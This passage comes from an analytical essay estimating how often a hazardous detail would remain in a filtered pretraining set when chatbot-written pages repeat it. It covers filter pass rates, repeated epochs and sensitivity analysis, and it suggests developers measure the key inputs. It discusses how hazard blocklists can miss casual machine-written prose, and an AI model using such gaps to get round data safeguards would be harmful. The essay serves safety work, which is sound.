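The filtered model's training data would contain an average of about 20 correct statements of the detail. If only 0.1% of the pages on the subject state it, the average falls to 0.2, and there is an 82% chance that the data contains none.

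By the rough thresholds above, 20 exposures would be far too few for an eight-billion-parameter model, about half of what a 100-billion-parameter model needs, and more than enough for a trillion-parameter model. An average of 0.2 exposures would be too few for any of the three.

The table leaves out ordinary cleaning, which removes most web pages for reasons unrelated to hazards. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, the strictest of five common filters kept 2.1% of the crawl, or about 7% of its English text. If machine-written pages pass at that 7% rate, the 20 exposures fall to about 1.5. A looser filter kept 13% of the crawl, which by the same calculation would leave about nine exposures.

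That protection may not last. Mohri and colleagues found that large enough models, trained for long enough, did better with the unfiltered crawl than with any filtered version. They expect the same at full scale once developers have enough computing power. Developers who stop cleaning for quality could still filter for hazards, but they would have many more pages to screen. Training on the same text more than once also adds exposures, so four passes would turn 20 mentions into 80 exposures.

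The estimate is a product, so halving any input halves the result, but some inputs could be further off than others. Accuracy can raise the result by a factor of 2.5 at most, since no more than 100% of the statements can be correct. The filter's miss rate could raise it 20-fold if casual chatbot prose escaped the blocklist entirely. The share of pages that state the detail changed the result 100-fold in the two examples, and the share of pages on the subject could easily be wrong by as much. These last two inputs could change the estimate most, and nobody seems to have measured them.

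A developer is well placed to measure both. Its hazard filter already picks out pages on the subject, and an AI-writing detector could show how many of those pages are machine-written. Experts could then privately check a sample for the detail. This would miss any pages the filter fails to flag, so the developer would also need to search some unflagged text for everyday descriptions of the subject.
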